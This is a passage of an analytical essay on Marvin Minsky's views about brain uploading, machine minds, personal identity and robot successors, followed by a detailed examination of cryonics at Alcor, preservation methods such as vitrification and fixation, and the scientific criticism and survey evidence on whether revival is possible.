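| What is counted | Approximate size |
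|---|---|
| A century of memories at 2 bits a second, 12 hours a day | 3 × 10⁹ bits (0.4 gigabytes) |
| A century of learning at 10 bits a second, day and night | 3 × 10¹⁰ bits (4 gigabytes) |
| The strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits (60 terabytes) |
| The same strengths, with the two cells each synapse joins | 8 × 10¹⁵ bits (1 petabyte) |
| Raw microscope images of a whole human brain | 2 × 10²² bits (2–2.8 zettabytes) |

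The synapse strengths alone take up more than 150,000 times as much space as Minsky's century of memories. He noticed the difference, and wrote that a hundred trillion synapses leave "plenty of room" for a few billion bits. Zheng and Meister think the brain has enough capacity to store things wastefully.

In principle, an engineer might be able to copy only the few gigabytes if someone knew exactly how genes and experience produce a brain's wiring. Without that knowledge, nobody can tell which differences between synapses hold a memory and which are accidents, so it is safest to copy them all. Some of the accidents may matter too, since chance affects how a brain grows and might help make one person different from another. Minsky's few billion bits are a fair guide to the size of an extra memory, which he thought would one day fit into a package as small as a pea, but a poor guide to how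 much data is needed to copy a person.

### A million times faster

Minsky thought we could design minds that think a million times faster than we do, because events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in about half a minute and 114 years' thinking in an hour.

A brain's slow parts all work at once, so fast parts do not automatically make a fast brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one simplified mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second. If human neurons need the same, simulating a whole brain at normal speed would take between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The largest supercomputers of the mid-2020s manage about 10¹⁸, so they can do the arithmetic fast enough, but memory and the links between processors limit them. Running the simulation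 a million times faster would take at least 26,000 of these supercomputers, and perhaps more than 300,000.

The computers could not be spread over a large site, either. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to cross a human brain. In a brain a million times faster, it would have to cross in ten billionths of a second, and light travels only three metres in that time. The whole machine would have to fit into a small room without overheating. Minsky's argument therefore depends on the computers "as small as synapses" that he expected from nanotechnology, which nobody has built.

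If someone did build such a mind, the rest of the world would seem very slow to it. Waiting ten seconds for a person to answer a question would feel like almost four months. The mind could do a lot of mathematics in that time, but a one-year drug trial would feel like a million years.

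## The 1994 essay: what a mind is and why robots would be our children

In the rest of "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", Minsky discussed whether a machine that did everything a brain does would have a mind, and whose mind it would be. He then argued that people should welcome intelligent machines, even those that were not copies of a person. Much of his reasoning comes from his Society of Mind theory, published eight years earlier.

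### How a child builds a tower

Minsky's main example of the theory is a child playing with blocks. He knew how hard this was, because he, Papert and their students had spent years on a robot that looked at a structure of blocks through cameras and copied it with a mechanical hand. In *The World of Blocks*, a section of the 1986 book, he imagined that the child's mind contains an agent called Builder, which makes towers. Builder does almost nothing itself except switch on other agents:

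1. Begin chooses a place for the tower.
2. Add puts on another block. It does this by switching on Find, Get and Put, which locate a block, pick it up and place it.
3. Find relies on See, which has to recognise a block of any colour or size, even when something partly hides it.
4. Get relies on Grasp and on Move, which has to guide the arm without hitting the tower.
5. End stops the work when the tower is high enough.

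The agents also have to work together. If Find picked a block from the bottom of the tower, Grasp would knock the tower down.

Someone watching Builder would think it knew how to build towers, but inside it they would find only switches turning each other on and off. Minsky called Builder an agency when he meant the whole group that does the job, and an agent when he meant one part with no knowledge of its own. His rule was to replace any agent that had to do something complicated with a group of simpler ones, because otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside.

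Minsky thought a mind needs several ways to represent the same thing, because any one method will sometimes fail. He used small numbers as an example in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982). You can tell that there are three things by counting aloud as you point, or by matching them one-to-one with another set of three. You can think of five as a two and a three, or as a familiar shape such as a pentagon. He thought it foolish to ask which of these is the real meaning of the number, since each works in different situations and people can switch between them.

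Something also has to detect when a method is failing. In *B-Brains*, Minsky proposed dividing the brain into an A-brain, connected to the outside world, and a B-brain, connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain could learn to recognise when the A-brain was repeating itself without making progress, and suppress some of its agents, without understanding what the A-brain was trying to do. It would sometimes mistake useful repetition for this problem. If a person was adding up a long column of figures, the B-brain might interfere, and the person would complain of being bored.

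Nothing in this scheme is in charge of everything. In *One Self or Many?*, Minsky asked what use a mind would be if it contained a little person who did all the wanting and choosing. He reserved the word "self" for a collection of ideas people have about what their minds are and ought to be. *Minsky's Society of Mind*, from Closer to Truth, quotes him as saying in 2007 that "there's no place that knows everything".

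Brain injuries support the general picture, since damage in one place can take away a single ability and leave the rest intact. The details were mostly speculation, but the 1994 essay depends only on the general picture. Minsky told a television interviewer that each of the book's three hundred pages had a little theory on it, and that he didn't really care if 250 of them were wrong.

### No magical spark

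Many philosophers thought machines would always lack some essential thing, such as consciousness or a soul. Minsky replied that every proof of this assumed what it set out to prove, "the existence of some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He agreed that machines lacked something, but thought it was dozens or hundreds of separate ingredients. A typical program had one way of representing its problem, and if that failed, it stopped or produced nonsense, whereas a person would try something else. Minsky thought that if engineers gave a machine several representations and a way to switch between them when it got stuck, "you'd certainly think it was conscious".

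This is a good answer to anyone who argues that machines can never think because present machines are stupid. But it concerns what an observer would think, and the observer could be wrong, as the philosopher John Searle had already objected.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the symbols by shape, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules would have nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought brains produce minds through their physical causal powers, and that an artificial mind would need equal powers. Simulating a brain would not provide them, just as simulating a rainstorm does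 not make anyone wet.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system in the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), compared this to Jekyll and Hyde. The man is different from the process he carries out, and the process may understand Chinese although the man does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point in The New York Review of Books, complaining that nobody had claimed the system gave the man any special powers.

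Minsky published his own comment on Searle's paper under the title "Decentralized Minds", and his theory makes McCarthy's reply less strange than it sounds. In *Overlapping Minds*, another section of the book, he suggested that one brain may contain several minds that know as little of each other as tenants in a rooming house. Some might even be more "conscious" than you are, in the sense of keeping fuller records of their own activity. If so, a man's failure to understand Chinese does not prove that nothing in his head understands it. Minsky could use this point to block Searle's argument, but not to show that programs understand.

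When Horgan spent a day with Minsky at MIT in May 1993, Minsky called consciousness a "trivial" issue that he had already solved (Horgan, 2026, *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*). He described it as a "low-grade system for keeping records" and said that programs in the language LISP, which can retrace their own steps, were therefore "extremely conscious", much more so than people. He had argued in 1982 that people are only slightly aware of what goes on in their minds and make up most of the rest.

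He was probably right about how little people notice of their own thinking. But keeping records is only one thing people mean by consciousness, and it isn't what worried Searle. A program might have a perfect record of its steps and still feel nothing. Minsky would have called this another appeal to the magical spark, and that charge fits some of his opponents. At one conference, the neurophysiologist John Eccles had defended a mind distinct from the brain. Minsky, in *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, asked him why a trillion parts were not enough: "Why must there be a trillion and one?" Eccles protested that he had never thought of the mind as one additional part. The charge fits Searle even less well, because he agreed that brains are machines. He thought that people who believed programs could have minds were separating mind from matter themselves, because they assumed that what a mind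 is made of is irrelevant.

Their disagreement matters to anyone who wants a new brain. In a 1992 book, Searle considered replacing a brain with silicon chips a little at a time. The patient might notice no difference, or might go blind, try to say so, and hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Minsky has a good answer to the second possibility. In his theory, trying to say "I'm blind" is itself the work of many agencies, and if they all do exactly what they did before, nothing is left over to make the attempt. But the theory gives no answer to the possibility that the thinking continues as before while the experience fades. If that could happen, replacing a brain would be a way of dying that nobody, including the machine that took over, would notice.

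### Is the copy you?

Minsky's theory explains why someone might hope to survive in the new brain if Searle is wrong and that brain is conscious. If Builder depends only on what Grasp does when Builder switches it on, an engineer can replace Grasp with anything that does the same thing. In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, Minsky compared thinking to a ball rolling down a hill. The rolling is what the ball does over a period of time, not the ball itself or a second object in another world, and a mind is likewise what a brain does.

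The comparison also shows what he still had to explain. If another ball rolls down in exactly the same way, there are two rollings.

Minsky's fullest treatment is in *Individual Identities*, a section near the end of *The Society of Mind*. He imagined borrowing your boat, secretly replacing every board and bringing it back. He thought the question of whether it was still your boat had no definite answer, because "same" is always a matter of degree. He then imagined replacing each of your brain cells with a chip that did the same job and had the same connections. The resulting machine would have your thoughts and memories, and would insist that it was you. He considered the question of whether it was right "merely a matter of words". He answered the objection that the chips would leave out some tiny interactions by pointing out that you also differ slightly from the person you were a moment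 ago.

That reply deals with critics who demand an exact likeness. Others say that even a perfect copy of you is somebody else. They can support this with a version of the boat story that Thomas Hobbes added in the seventeenth century, in which someone saves the old boards and puts them back together. There are then two boats, and they can't both be the one you lent.

In the 1950s, the philosopher Bernard Williams made the same point about people. If a man today could become Guy Fawkes by acquiring all of Fawkes's memories and character, the man's brother could too. They can't both be Guy Fawkes, because they are two different people. Williams concluded that having Fawkes's memories and character is not enough to make someone Guy Fawkes.

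His argument has more force against copying than against gradual replacement. If a machine scans your brain and builds another, you may still exist alongside the copy, and if someone then kills you, the copy's survival may not console you much. If surgeons replace your brain a few cells at a time, there is only ever one candidate for being you. Minsky's story begins with replacing your cells and ends with a "new machine" that duplicates you, but he doesn't comment on the shift.

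Moravec described a case between replacement and copying in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. Surgeons cut the bundle of fibres between the two halves of your brain and connect the ends through a computer. At first the computer only passes the signals along and monitors them. Then it learns to imitate you, and as your brain fails with age, it takes over. This is gradual, but the computer learns by monitoring a working brain, so it is arguably a copy made slowly. Replacement is more convincing than copying because each new part takes over the job of an old part inside a system that keeps running, and a gradual process does not necessarily work that way.

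Even so, it would be odd if your survival depended on whether somebody in the next room was putting your old cells back together. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this to argue that people ask the wrong question about survival. In his best-known example, a machine scans and destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. In another version, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live and can talk to the replica. Parfit thought that once you know all the facts about the two bodies and their mental lives, there is no further fact about which one is you. He held that what matters is whether your memories, intentions and character continue, whatever the cause, and that dying with a replica on Mars is therefore about as good as ordinary survival.

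Minsky agreed with Parfit that nothing deep depends on the word "same", but Parfit also said what people should care about instead. In *The Self*, a draft chapter of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) advised people to ask which of their models of themselves would best serve their present purposes. This is sensible advice for someone wondering whether they have changed since college, but not much help to a patient who is deciding whether to let a surgeon scan and then destroy their brain, and who wants to know whether they will wake up. Minsky needed something like Parfit's claim that there is nothing further to find out.

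His own plans suggest that he accepted it, at least some of the time. He told Horgan that if he had a backup copy of himself, he would like to try LSD or convert to a religion, which he considered dangerous to the brain. But the backup would restore a Minsky who had never tried them, and the damaged one would be no better off. He also wanted to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma felt when playing, but thought he would need all of Ma's memories to find out, and would then no longer be Minsky. Horgan took this as an admission that minds are "irreducible and unknowable". Minsky's remark fits better with the view that a mind's contents make it the mind it is, which is also why he ruled out brain transplants.

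### Does a dissolved self need five hundred years?

Minsky's account of the self removes one worry about uploading, which is that an engineer might copy everything about a person except the soul. Mind Hacks' *The Society of Mind* (2006) quotes his view that the value of a self lies in "its vast constructed crust" and not in some precious core. If he is right, an engineer might be able to copy the part of a self that gives it value.

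The same account makes survival seem less important. Parfit wrote that when he stopped believing in a deep fact about who he was, his own death seemed less bad to him. Minsky believed much the same about the self but wanted to live for centuries. His reason, which his scientist friends shared, was that there were so many things to find out and problems to solve. But someone else could solve the problems. A better reason would be that death destroys skill and knowledge that took a lifetime to build and that no one else has.

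That reason gets weaker as the person changes. If someone keeps 90 per cent of their knowledge, habits and aims from each decade to the next, about half a per cent of the original remains after five hundred years. Williams argued in 1973 that a person who lived for ever would either stay the same and become hopelessly bored or change until the later life was hardly theirs. Minsky would have chosen to change. He told Horgan that the important thing was "to grow" and not to remain in "our own present stupid state". But by Minsky's own standard of sameness, someone who grows that much is more like a distant descendant of the person who had the first operation, and uploading begins to look like a way of having children.

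### "Us" and "them"

In the essay, Minsky says that people will eventually replace every part of themselves, then asks whether this means that machines will replace us. He thinks it makes little sense to talk of "us" and "them", and prefers Moravec's suggestion that we think of future machines as our "mind-children".

He treated two cases as one. If people turn into machines bit by bit, there may be no point at which "we" end and "they" begin. But Moravec mostly meant robots that engineers would develop from simpler robots. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected four generations of them, with the brainpower of a reptile in 2000–2010 and of a human by 2030–2040. None of these robots would ever have been a person, so someone who stayed biological while they took over the world would have good reason to say "them".

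Minsky relied on the comparison with children for that case. He wrote that people are not the final product of evolution, and that evolution is now speeding up because designers can work to a plan and pass on what they have learned. A blacksmith's children do not inherit his strong arms or his skill, but a machine could start with all the knowledge stored in its predecessor. Parents expect to die before their children and usually hope the children will do better, so they can accept such a future without feeling defeated.

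When Horgan objected that discoveries by machines would be machine science, not human science, Minsky said, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. The accusation makes sense only if machine scientists would have interests that people could wrong them by ignoring, and Searle's objection casts doubt on that. It also misses Horgan's point, because people could be proud of what machines discover and still regret not understanding it.

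Minsky also didn't think much would be lost. He told Horgan that people are just "dressed up chimpanzees", and in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (1998) he complained that we are "too shallow, slow, and ignorant". Someone who likes people more than he did could accept all his forecasts and still not want machines to succeed us.

### The failures of ethics

Minsky thought no popular system of ethics, religious or humanist, could deal even with the choices people already faced, such as how many people should live on Earth and what sorts of people they should be. Machines would add choices about what our mind-children should know, how many we should make, and who should decide what they are like. He complained that traditional ethics values only individuals, and he wanted to consider the rights of "super-persons" such as cultures and sciences too. He also imagined compiling two people's minds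 into a new, merged one.

These are good questions, but Minsky answered almost none of them. Giving rights to cultures and sciences is also risky, because individuals may be harmed for their sake. A person might agree that science is valuable and still object to dying early so that it can advance.

While preparing the article, Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups and polled them informally. At least three quarters of them seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether five hundred years would be boring, and what they would do if they outlived all their friends. Minsky suspected that they secretly felt they did not deserve to live so long, and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous, since they had little to lose. His scientist friends had few such worries about long life.

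The polls are weak evidence of what most people think, because Minsky polled only whoever happened to be listening to him. His interpretation is also unfair. Fear of outliving your friends is an ordinary reason for not wanting a very long life, and anyone with friends has something important to lose. Carrico (2016), a critic of such ideas, quoted a blunter version, in which Minsky said that ordinary citizens "wouldn't know what to do with eternal life" and that the masses lack clear-cut goals. Minsky had more respect for the objection that old people must die so that young ones can weed out worn-out ideas. He answered that if people are near their intellectual limits, young ones won't get much further either. This supports making better minds, but it doesn't show that the old ones should stay.

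### What would they inherit?

Minsky's last paragraph begins, "Will robots inherit the earth? Yes, but they will be our children." He never says what would make the robots take after us. Human children share their parents' genes, grow up with them and depend on other people all their lives, yet they sometimes reject everything their parents believe. A robot would have none of these ties unless somebody built in a substitute.

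Minsky's theory of attachment learning could have helped. In *Glossary and Bibliography*, at the end of *The Society of Mind*, he says that children who learn from strangers or by trial and error mostly find better ways to reach goals they already have. When someone they are attached to is present, they tend to change the goals themselves. On this theory, a machine might acquire human values if engineers gave it a capacity for attachment and people then brought it up. Minsky told Horgan that a machine built on a complete theory of the mind would "start as a baby" and grow up by watching films and playing with things.

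In the essay, however, he saw an advantage in the fact that engineers could build new brains that already knew a great deal when switched on. According to his own theory, people acquire many of their goals in childhood, which such a machine would skip. Its designers would have to write the goals in directly, and he had warned in 1984 that people do not know their own goals well enough to do that.

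Moravec had thought harder about control. He expected fully automated companies to run the economy by the middle of the twenty-first century, while people lived on taxes from those companies. People would keep the vote and not extend it to robots, write something like Asimov's laws of robotics into the character of each company, and have law-abiding companies suppress the rogues. The machines would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". These are real proposals, whether or not they would work, but nobody treats children like this. Moravec himself called it "disenfranchised bondage", and defended it by arguing that engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role.

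If robots would be our children, we would also have duties to them as parents. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if we made machines like us in every morally relevant respect, we would owe them more than we owe human strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence. According to Christianity Today's *Ramifications of Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas asked Moravec in the 1980s whether a court could prosecute him for programming a machine to feel terror. Minsky used the comparison with children mainly to reassure people about losing their place in the world, and said much less about what they would owe the machines.

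He did write a dialogue on the rights of minds, "Alienable Rights". His MIT home page, *Marvin Minsky*, dates it to 1992, and it appeared in print in 1993. The title reverses the US Declaration of Independence's phrase "unalienable Rights", meaning rights that nobody can take away. Such rights are hard to apply to minds that can copy themselves. If each copy has a vote, a candidate could win an election by making enough copies. If only the original has one, anyone who has moved into a machine may have lost theirs. And if a mind has a backup, it is unclear whether deleting the running version is murder or something more like destroying a day's work. To answer, a court would have to decide what makes one mind the same as another, a question Minsky had called a matter of words.

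### A religion for engineers?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, interpreted popular books on robotics and AI, especially those by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as a modern form of Jewish and Christian apocalypse. He made this comparison in a 2008 article and in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient apocalyptic writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world. They looked forward to a new and perfect world, where people would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in the books on robots, with evolution or technology in place of God.

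Minsky's essay fits Geraci's description in several ways. Its title echoes the promise in the Gospel of Matthew that the meek shall inherit the earth. In the online version, he looks forward to a time when people are "delivered from the limitations of biology" and have "the option of immortality", new bodies, and minds that work a million times faster. Carrico was ruder than Geraci, calling Minsky a "robocultic techno-immortalist".

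The resemblance may explain why some readers find the story attractive, but it isn't evidence that the story is false. Doctors also want to free people from disease and early death, and we judge their vaccines by whether they work, not by whether they remind us of the Book of Revelation. But hope did make Minsky careless in places in the essay. He had little patience with people who did not want to live for five hundred years, and he assumed without argument that machine successors would carry on something of value.

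Minsky disliked religion, which proves nothing by itself, since people can borrow from traditions they reject. But his idea of a good future was also unlike the usual heaven. In *The Soul*, he objected that a soul which lasts for ever but cannot learn has "a destiny the same as death". He wanted endless change, including changes that would leave little of the original person. He closed the essay by saying that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that it was "our job" to see that their work did not end in "meaningless waste". He evidently thought that people could fail at this job, whereas in an apocalypse God guarantees the ending.

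## Cryonics and the Alcor foundation

Minsky was 67 when *Scientific American* published the essay, and he could not count on living until surgeons were able to replace a brain. Cryonics is meant for people in that position.

Minsky supported the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Scottsdale, Arizona. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, Alcor dates from 1972 and is the largest of the three main cryonics organisations. An earlier group in California had relied on relatives to pay for refrigeration. Most families stopped paying after a year or two, the group went bankrupt, and the bodies thawed. The exception was James Bedford, whom enthusiasts froze in 1967 and who is now at Alcor. Alcor takes payment in advance, much as cemeteries do for the upkeep of graves. Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics* (2016), put the foundation's membership at 1,054 at the end of 2015, counting only people who had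 signed contracts and arranged funding. Alcor was then storing about 140 people, some as heads or brains only.

### What Minsky signed and said

Advising Alcor, endorsing cryonics and arranging to be preserved are different commitments, and the evidence that Minsky made them is not equally good.

Alcor confirmed in 2016 that Minsky was a member of its Scientific Advisory Board, but did not say when he had joined or what he had done there. He may only have lent Alcor his name.

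He also signed Biostasis' *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics*, which dates his signature to 19 March 2004, the earliest date on the list. Drexler and Merkle signed the same day, as did Roy Walford, whose figures on lifespan Minsky had used ten years earlier. The signatories called cryonics "a legitimate science-based endeavor" and saw "a credible possibility" that, under the best conditions, it could preserve enough information in the brain for doctors to one day restore the person to full health.

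That is a modest claim, since one chance in fifty might count as a credible possibility. Signing the letter does not endorse any particular organisation, according to a note underneath it. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth signed in 2010 but later called Alcor "a small, highly-suspect company" in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. The letter and the advisory board aren't independent sources of expert support, because all eight scientific advisers Alcor listed by 2024 had signed the letter. Three of them worked on molecular nanotechnology and none was a neuroscientist.

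Minsky (2007) explained his own reasons for supporting cryonics in *New Prospects of Immortality*. He began by quoting a 1773 letter in which Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and revived a century later to see America. Minsky thought people might be able to copy their minds into machines late in the twenty-first century. Since nobody could do this yet, he told readers who wanted immortality that "your only present option" was to have a cryonics company preserve their brains. He added that cryonics needed more research but lacked the money for it, and that the same research would help transplant surgeons.

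Cryonics was therefore a stopgap for Minsky, who wanted a copy of his mind. He was annoyed at having to wait, and blamed monotheistic religion for holding back science since Archimedes. Without it, he suggested, people might have been choosing the length of their lives by 300 AD. This is poor history, because Rome was still officially pagan at that date, so monotheism can hardly explain why so few people had built on Archimedes in the previous five centuries.

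Minsky probably signed up himself. The evidence comes from Extro-3, a transhumanist conference in 1997, where Drexler publicly presented him with the bracelet that Alcor gives to all new members, which carries emergency contact details and basic instructions. The presentation may have been only a gesture. Alcor also loses members every year, often because they can no longer afford membership, so the bracelet doesn't show what arrangements Minsky had almost two decades later.

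### The information argument

Merkle, who helped invent public-key cryptography and joined Alcor in 1989, has argued for cryonics in detail. He begins by noting that doctors sometimes declare a patient dead when they could still restart the heart, because the patient has asked not to be resuscitated. Legal death therefore depends partly on what people decide to do. It also depends on the era, since paramedics now revive people whom a doctor in 1900 would have given up on.

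Merkle wants a criterion for death that will not change when medicine improves. On his view, a person is dead only when no technology could recover the information in the brain that made up their memories and character. He calls this information-theoretic death. You can piece together a torn letter, but you can't recover one after someone burns it and stirs the ashes. More exactly, information is gone when two different brains would have ended up in the same damaged state, because nobody could then work out which one was the original.

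Because cold halts decay, any information that survives the first few days should still be there centuries later. Merkle expects future doctors to examine the tissue, work out how it was arranged before the damage, and repair it with molecular machines like Drexler's.

The criterion is sensible, but it gives no way to check whether a particular brain meets it. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle argues that there is evidence that current methods preserve the information and none that they destroy it, and that molecular nanotechnology is inevitable. He concludes that cryonics will work, barring a nuclear war or some other accident. Chemists dispute the claim about nanotechnology. The claim about evidence is weak because neuroscientists do not know exactly how a brain stores memories, so they can't check whether a preserved brain still has them, and they would have little evidence of loss even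 if all the memories were gone.

Merkle also writes as if the information either survives or does not, but a patient might lose ten years of memories, or keep a large vocabulary but lose all sense of humor. Minsky thought being the same person was a matter of degree, so he could have counted either outcome as a partial rescue.

Merkle admits that a proper clinical trial of cryonics would take about a century. Researchers would preserve some people, wait, and see whether doctors could revive them. Dying people cannot wait for the result, so they have to choose between the experimental group, who are preserved, and the control group, who are buried or cremated.

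This is a good reason to try something unproven if it is cheap enough and has some chance of working. Inside Science's *Preserving Bodies in a Deep Freeze* (2017) put the minimum price of cryonics in the United States at about $28,000. That comes to $2.8 million for each life saved if the chance of revival is 1 per cent, and $28 million if it is 0.1 per cent. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so by that standard cryonics is worth the price at the higher chance but not at the lower one.

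### Turning a brain to glass

Ordinary freezing forms ice crystals that damage cells. The team that froze Bedford injected antifreeze into his arteries without first draining his blood, and later cryonicists feared that his body was badly damaged. When Alcor examined him in 1991, the ice cubes around him still had sharp corners, so he had at least stayed frozen.

Alcor now uses vitrification. Its staff replace the blood with a concentrated antifreeze solution that sets like glass as it cools, without forming ice. Researchers have used the same solution, called M22, to vitrify a rabbit's kidney, then warmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit, which survived with it as its only kidney. Small slices of brain have also recovered some function after vitrification.

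A whole brain is much harder to preserve. The solution draws water out of the tissue but does not spread through it easily, so the brain shrinks and its cells distort. In 2016 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity that Hayworth runs, was not satisfied that anyone had preserved a brain's connectome (all the connections between its nerve cells) in this way.

Vitrified tissue can also crack as it cools to −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The Cryonics Society, which promotes cryonics, says the information on either side of a crack may survive, but cracks would make repair far more difficult. Storing patients at a slightly higher temperature should reduce the cracking. Alcor received a warmer storage unit for 14 heads in 2008, and in 2026 the society described one for whole bodies.

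Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation adds a step before the antifreeze. Technicians pump glutaraldehyde, a poisonous fixative, through the blood vessels. It bonds proteins together, which holds them in place, and stops the tissue from decaying, so the antifreeze can go in slowly enough not to shrink the brain. A team led by Robert McIntyre at the company 21st Century Medicine preserved a rabbit's brain this way and stored it at −135 °C. Under an electron microscope, its circuits looked the same as those in brains treated only with the fixative. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded the team its prize for small mammals on 9 February 2016, sixteen days after Minsky died.

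| Method | What it keeps | What it damages or destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Vitrification | Some prospect that the cells could live again | Shrinks and distorts the brain; may crack it |
| Fixative alone, without freezing | Fine structure, at least at first | Kills the tissue; structure may decay in long storage |
| Fixative followed by vitrification | Connections between cells, without visible shrinkage | Kills the tissue; permanently alters its molecules |

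Alcor declined to adopt the fixative. Aschwin de Wolf, the editor of *Cryonics* magazine, called it "a dead end" for research that aims to bring the same tissue back to life. He noted that Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had discussed combining fixation with vitrification.

The better choice depends on what the patient hopes for. Someone who wants doctors to repair and restart their own brain has reason to prefer vitrification. Minsky hoped to have the contents of his brain copied into a machine, which would only require reading the original. For that purpose, a dead brain with its connections in place would be better than a shrunken one that might conceivably live again.

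### Hendricks and his critics

In September 2015 Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, attacked cryonics in *MIT Technology Review*. He granted that it might be theoretically possible to preserve the relevant features of a brain in dead tissue, but wrote that this "certainly is not happening now". He called reviving or simulating a person from the tissue that cryonics companies store "an abjectly false hope".

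His main example was the worm *C. elegans*. In a passage that readers discussed under Ruzeil's LessWrong post *MIT Technology Review* (2015), he pointed out that researchers have a complete map of the connections between the worm's 302 nerve cells, but the map lacks most of the information needed to simulate its mind. A preserved human connectome may likewise not be enough to simulate a person's mind.

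In *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Merkle complained that Hendricks had given no references, and emailed him to ask for some. The request was reasonable, but Merkle also wants opponents who would deny people cryonics to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it does not work. That might be a fair standard for banning cryonics, but it is far too high for merely doubting a treatment that has never revived anyone.

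Hayworth objected that Hendricks had confused what Alcor was selling with what might be possible if scientists and doctors took up the research seriously. Hayworth conceded a good deal with this reply, since it is little help to people already in Alcor's tanks.

Biostasis' *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* suggests instead that revival could mean repairing the original brain. Doctors who restart a drowned child's heart do not need to simulate the child's mind, and people repairing a nearly intact preserved brain might not need to simulate a mind either. But the more damaged the brain is, the more they would have to infer about its original state, which would require the kind of knowledge that Hendricks said was missing.

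An experiment on worms also supports cryonics. Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco vitrified or slowly froze worms that had learned to respond to a smell, then revived and tested them. As quoted in Alcor's *Scientists’ Cryonics FAQ*, they found that the process had not altered the mechanisms behind the memory. So low temperatures don't necessarily erase a memory. But a human brain is much harder to soak in antifreeze and cool evenly than a worm a millimetre long. The worms were also alive when they were cooled, whereas Alcor has to wait until its patients are declared dead.

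Hendricks's point about missing information applies even to the rabbit brain that won the prize. Its connections were visible, but Kording and colleagues later argued that seeing them is not enough. MIT raised a similar doubt in 2018, when it ended a contract with Nectome, the company McIntyre had founded to develop the method. According to Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome* (2018), MIT said neuroscientists could not yet tell whether any method preserves all the kinds of biomolecules involved in memory and the mind.

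Minsky was less worried, because he thought brains must have evolved to be insensitive to their smallest details. But he wrote in 2007 that it could be many years before anyone knew which structures a copy would have to reproduce. Until then, nobody can be sure that preservation keeps those structures.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some newer evidence comes from the brain of L. Stephen Coles, who studied extremely old people and signed the open letter. Alcor preserved his brain after he died in December 2014. Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist at 21st Century Medicine, examined it and thought it astonishingly well preserved. According to the Cryonics Society, Fahy's group has published research on how well M22 preserves the brain's microscopic structure and found "very encouraging results", even in poor conditions. Alcor welcomed this in February 2026 as narrowing the gap between present science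 and revival. John Bischof, an engineer who works on preserving organs, objected that Coles's brain was not alive.

Bischof's objection is decisive if the aim is to restart the brain with present technology. It matters much less to someone who wants a copy or expects molecular machines to repair dead cells. But Fahy's group also developed M22, so other laboratories ought to check the group's results.

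McKenzie's *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American doctors. Their median estimate was that preservation under ideal conditions had a 25.5 per cent chance of keeping enough information for future revival. Some 28 per cent found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation would make revival possible, while 47 per cent found it somewhat or very implausible. About 71 per cent supported giving dying patients anti-clotting drugs, which would help the preserving fluids get through.

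These figures are higher than a reader of Hendricks's article would expect, but most doctors are not experts on how brains store memories. Andrew McKenzie signed the open letter in 2023, so the survey was not the work of a sceptic.

The doctors' estimate covers only one of the things that have to go right. Conditions must also be close to ideal, the organisation must survive long enough, someone must develop the technology, and people must then choose to use it. If each of these four has an even chance, multiplying them by the doctors' estimate gives an overall chance of about 1.6 per cent. At $28,000, that would still be a reasonable purchase by the regulators' standard. But the even chances are only a guess, and if each were one in five, the overall chance would be 0.04 per cent.

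### Drexler and Minsky on the same shelf

Michael Seidl, a lawyer with a doctorate in English, joined Alcor in 1998 and has spent many years on its board. Alcor traces his interest in cryonics to the summer of 1990, when he read *Engines of Creation* and *The Society of Mind* at almost the same time.

Together, the two books could persuade someone to consider cryonics. Drexler described machines that might repair a frozen brain, but a reader could still wonder whether the repaired brain would contain the same person. Minsky argued that a mind is what a brain's parts do, so restoring every part as it was would restore the person. Readers who expected to die before such machines existed could use cryonics to wait for them.

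Alcor said in 2017 that reviving its patients would require very advanced technology, "such as molecular nanotechnology". If Smalley was right about assemblers, the patients may never be repaired. Copying a brain depends less on such technology, because researchers already slice and photograph chemically fixed brains without molecular machines. But copying is a way to survive only if Minsky was right about identity. Someone who thinks that a perfect copy would be a second person could still hope to wake up in their own repaired brain.

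### Alcor's statement of January 2016

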